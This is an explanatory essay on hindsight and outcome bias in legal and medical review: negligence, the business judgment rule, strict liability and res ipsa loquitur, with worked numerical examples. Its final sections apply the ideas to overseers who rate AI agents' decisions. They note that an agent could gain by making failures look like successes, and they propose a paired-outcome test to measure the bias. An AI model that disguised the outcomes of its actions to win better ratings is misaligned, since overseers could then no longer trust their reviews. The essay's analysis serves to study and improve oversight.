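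Earlier attempts to reduce hindsight bias had mostly failed too. According to Kamin and Rachlinski's review, researchers had told people to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers and warned them about the bias, all without success. Making people state reasons why things might have gone another way had helped somewhat. The judge's instruction only encouraged jurors to imagine other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested a verdict form on which jurors would have to write those outcomes down, but they didn't test one.

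Outcomes may also sway reviewers less if they have already committed to a rating. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students rated the decision the same under both endings in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The outcome had a larger effect in the replication, where nobody had an earlier answer to repeat. But the replication also used a different group of people and only one of the original cases, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from memory.

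The surest remedy for hindsight bias is to hide the outcome from reviewers. According to AHRQ's patient-safety website, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest x-rays differently from those who don't. AHRQ therefore recommends that an independent panel assess how doctors provided care without learning the patient's outcome, which amounts to ex ante approval.

Hiding the outcome is harder in court, because jurors know from the lawsuit itself that something went wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to hold a separate hearing on negligence before the jury learns about the accident, but consider it very difficult in practice. Courts already commonly use a more modest version, in which jurors decide liability before they consider damages. This could at least keep them from hearing in detail about the severity of the injury, which swayed the anesthesiologists.

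### Rules that leave less room for hindsight

US courts also limit second-guessing of company directors through the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise, however much money the company lost.

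Under the business judgment rule, courts look at how directors made a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The price was well above the shares' market price, but Delaware's supreme court still found the directors grossly negligent because they hadn't informed themselves properly. The disadvantage of the rule is that it also protects directors who study the right reports and then make a foolish choice.

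In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges and juries must assess a police officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and hurried into a shop for orange juice, but he saw a long line and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries in the encounter that followed. The police then learned that nothing had happened at the shop. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the reasonable-officer test.

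The principle is sound, since the officers couldn't have known what they found out later. But as a way to change how jurors think, it resembles the warning that had no effect in the drawbridge experiment. The business judgment rule probably does more to limit hindsight bias, because it removes a question instead of asking people to answer it while ignoring the outcome.

### What doctors do and what they should do

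Courts have traditionally judged doctors by the custom of their profession. Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* explains that in most other negligence cases, following a trade's custom is only evidence of reasonable care, because a whole trade can be careless. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Hand still held the owners responsible.

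Doctors have had more protection. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes the conventional view that only professionals may set their own legal standard through their customary practices. New Jersey, for instance, has told jurors for decades to compare a doctor with the average physician in the same field, given the scientific knowledge at the time. Jurors must take the standard from expert witnesses and may not guess at it.

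Judging doctors by medical custom leaves less room for hindsight than the Hand formula does, because jurors determine what most doctors did at the time instead of estimating how risky the treatment looked. But the experts who testify still know what happened to the patient, and the standard protects doctors who followed a custom even if it was a bad one.

Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) describes the best-known exception, *Helling v. Carey* (1974). A 32-year-old woman lost her sight to glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors can detect with a simple pressure test. Eye specialists didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had it. Washington's supreme court found the doctor negligent despite this custom.

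The judges knew that the woman had gone blind, so hindsight may have influenced their decision. But the decision may also be right by Hand's formula. If a test cost $10, testing 25,000 people to find one case would cost $250,000. Many people would pay that to save somebody's sight, assuming that the test is reliable and treatment works. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which could make routine testing a bad idea.

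In May 2024 the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and law professors, approved its first restatement on medical malpractice. Restatements summarize and try to improve judge-made law, and courts often cite them, though they aren't binding. This one defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, which include the medical knowledge, treatments and resources available at the time. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, part of a law school's teaching materials, custom now informs the standard but does not determine it.

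Under the change, courts judge doctors by what competent doctors should do rather than what doctors usually do. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (*JAMA*, 2025) notes that juries will sometimes be able to override customary practices that fall short of contemporary standards. This would let courts correct bad customs, but it also gives jurors a more open question, and knowing the outcome can influence their answer.

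The restatement limits this danger by still usually requiring patients to have an expert testify that the care was substandard. It also lets doctors use their compliance with an authoritative guideline as evidence that they were careful, but doesn't let patients use a departure from the guideline to prove negligence. It is too early to say how much will change. Healthcare Perspectives Blog had found no published court opinion examining the new standard as of March 2025, and it reports Peters's estimate that about 40% of states already used the language of reasonable care.

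### Judging by results on purpose

Under strict liability, unlike negligence, anyone who causes a certain kind of harm has to pay for it, however careful they were. Many countries apply strict liability to blasting with explosives, keeping wild animals or selling defective products. The court has to decide whether the defendant caused the harm and how much damage it did, but not whether they should have foreseen it. Hindsight bias about how likely the harm was beforehand therefore doesn't distort the ruling.

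Strict liability doesn't automatically make people take more precautions. If the shop had to pay for every fall, it would pay 0.005 × $10,000 = $50 on average, so it would still rather pay for falls than spend $100 on its steps.

Strict liability and negligence give the shop owner different incentives when the owner knows something the court doesn't. Suppose the owner has noticed that people slip on the third step whenever it rains, and puts the chance of a fall at 3%. Under strict liability, the owner expects to pay $300 and so spends the $100. Under negligence, the owner can expect to pay nothing if the court will never learn about the third step. Strict liability relies on the defendant's own forecast, just as hindsight approval relies on the agent's.

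The economist Steven Shavell identified another advantage of strict liability in his 1980 paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Harm depends on how often people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Negligence law doesn't make drivers pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, so it gives them no reason to consider those accidents when they decide how much to drive.

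Suppose a delivery company can make up to four trips a day, worth $60, $35, $15 and $5 to it. Each trip causes other people an average of $20 in accident losses, even with careful driving. Under negligence, the company drives carefully, pays for none of these losses and makes all four trips. Under strict liability, it makes only the two trips that are worth more than $20.

| Rule | Trips | Value to the company before liability | Average accident losses | Value minus losses |
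|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 4 | $115 | $80 | $35 |
| Strict liability | 2 | $95 | $40 | $55 |

A court could treat unnecessary trips as negligent, but it would have to know what each trip was worth. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the company. Similarly, an overseer who approves each of an agent's actions as reasonable may never ask whether the agent needed to take so many.

Shavell also showed that strict liability has a matching weakness. Victims who are fully compensated whenever they have been careful have no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to danger. A cyclist, for example, might keep using a busy truck route when a quiet road would do. None of the usual liability rules gives both sides the right incentive to limit their activity. Strict liability also makes people pay for bad luck. The economist Luigi Franzoni says liability law has two goals, encouraging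 precautions and spreading the risk of accidents. A small firm may be badly placed to bear that risk.

Strict liability depends above all on people finding out about the harm and what caused it. A factory that poisons a river pays nothing if nobody traces the pollution to it, so the prospect of paying gives it a reason to hide the source. The rule works better for a collapsed building than for a disease that appears 20 years after exposure, when nobody can establish the cause.

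### When an accident is evidence

Even when the question is whether somebody was careful, the outcome may help to answer it. Suppose surgeons are careless in 10% of operations. A careless operation injures the patient 5% of the time and a careful one 0.5% of the time. If a reviewer knows only that a patient was injured, the probability that the surgeon was careless is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.005) ≈ 53%

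The injury raises the probability from 10% to 53%, so a reviewer who ignored it would discard good evidence. If careful operations caused injuries 4% of the time instead, the probability would rise only to about 12%. If the reviewer had a complete recording showing exactly how careful the surgeon was, the injury would add no information, as the informativeness principle implies.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can properly affect a judgment when the decision-maker knew things that the reviewer doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the reviewer about them. They designed their experiments to rule this out by giving participants all the relevant information.

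Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without it. In *McDougald v. Perry*, a heavy spare tire fell from beneath a truck and hit the windshield of the vehicle behind. An appeals court ruled that the accident alone wasn't enough, but Florida's supreme court disagreed because spare tires don't normally come loose if somebody has secured and checked them. Surgical sponges left inside patients are another standard example.

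Courts don't apply this reasoning consistently. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that they have never systematically treated outcomes as a category of evidence about a decision's quality and that they handle such information in a "scattershot fashion".

An outcome can also reveal how risky something was all along. Suppose a member of the drawbridge committee thinks it equally likely that the river floods in 3% of winters or in 15%. The average is 9%, so hiring the operator isn't worthwhile. After a flood in the first winter, the higher figure is five times as likely as the lower one. The average becomes

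(5/6) × 15% + (1/6) × 3% = 13%

and the city should hire an operator for next winter. This is perfectly rational, and it is about the size of the change in the experiment. Weighting the reported averages by the number of students in each group gives about 9% for the committee and 13% for the jurors. The jurors' beliefs about the river may therefore have been sensible. Their mistake was to use what the flood had taught them when the judge had asked what the city could have known before it.

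### An overseer who already knows how it ended

An overseer who sees the result may be told to rate the decision and ignore how it turned out, much as Christiano suggested for the bridge that might collapse. The experiments suggest that this instruction alone won't work. The overseer may try to follow it, believe they have, and still rate decisions higher when they turned out well.

In the large replication, people rated the physician's decision 1.36 points higher on a seven-point scale when the operation succeeded. If an overseer rated an agent's decisions the same way, the agent would gain 1.36 points whenever it made a failure look like a success, which is enough to create an outcome incentive. The gap might be larger or smaller for an AI agent's decisions.

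Outcome knowledge can make the agent too cautious or too reckless, depending partly on which decisions the overseer reviews. Courts mostly see decisions that ended in harm, so their errors push people toward excessive precautions. An overseer who rates every decision will see the shop's slippery steps cause no trouble on 199 days out of 200. If they rate each day's decision by how the day went, leaving the steps unrepaired will usually look like good judgment, even if preventing the one serious fall would have justified the repair.

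Developers could measure how much outcomes affect overseers' ratings by using the method that Caplan and colleagues applied to anesthesiologists. They would take records of an agent's actions, write a good and a bad ending for each, and show the two versions to different overseers. The difference between the ratings directly estimates the effect. That difference is bias if the record contains everything the agent knew. Otherwise, some of it may be reasonable inference from the outcome, and a fuller record should shrink it.

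The test is easy to run on an AI overseer, because the same model can rate both versions in separate sessions without remembering the first. The outcome is also easier to hide from a model than from a juror, who inevitably knows there has been an accident, because developers can show the model only what the agent could have known when it acted.
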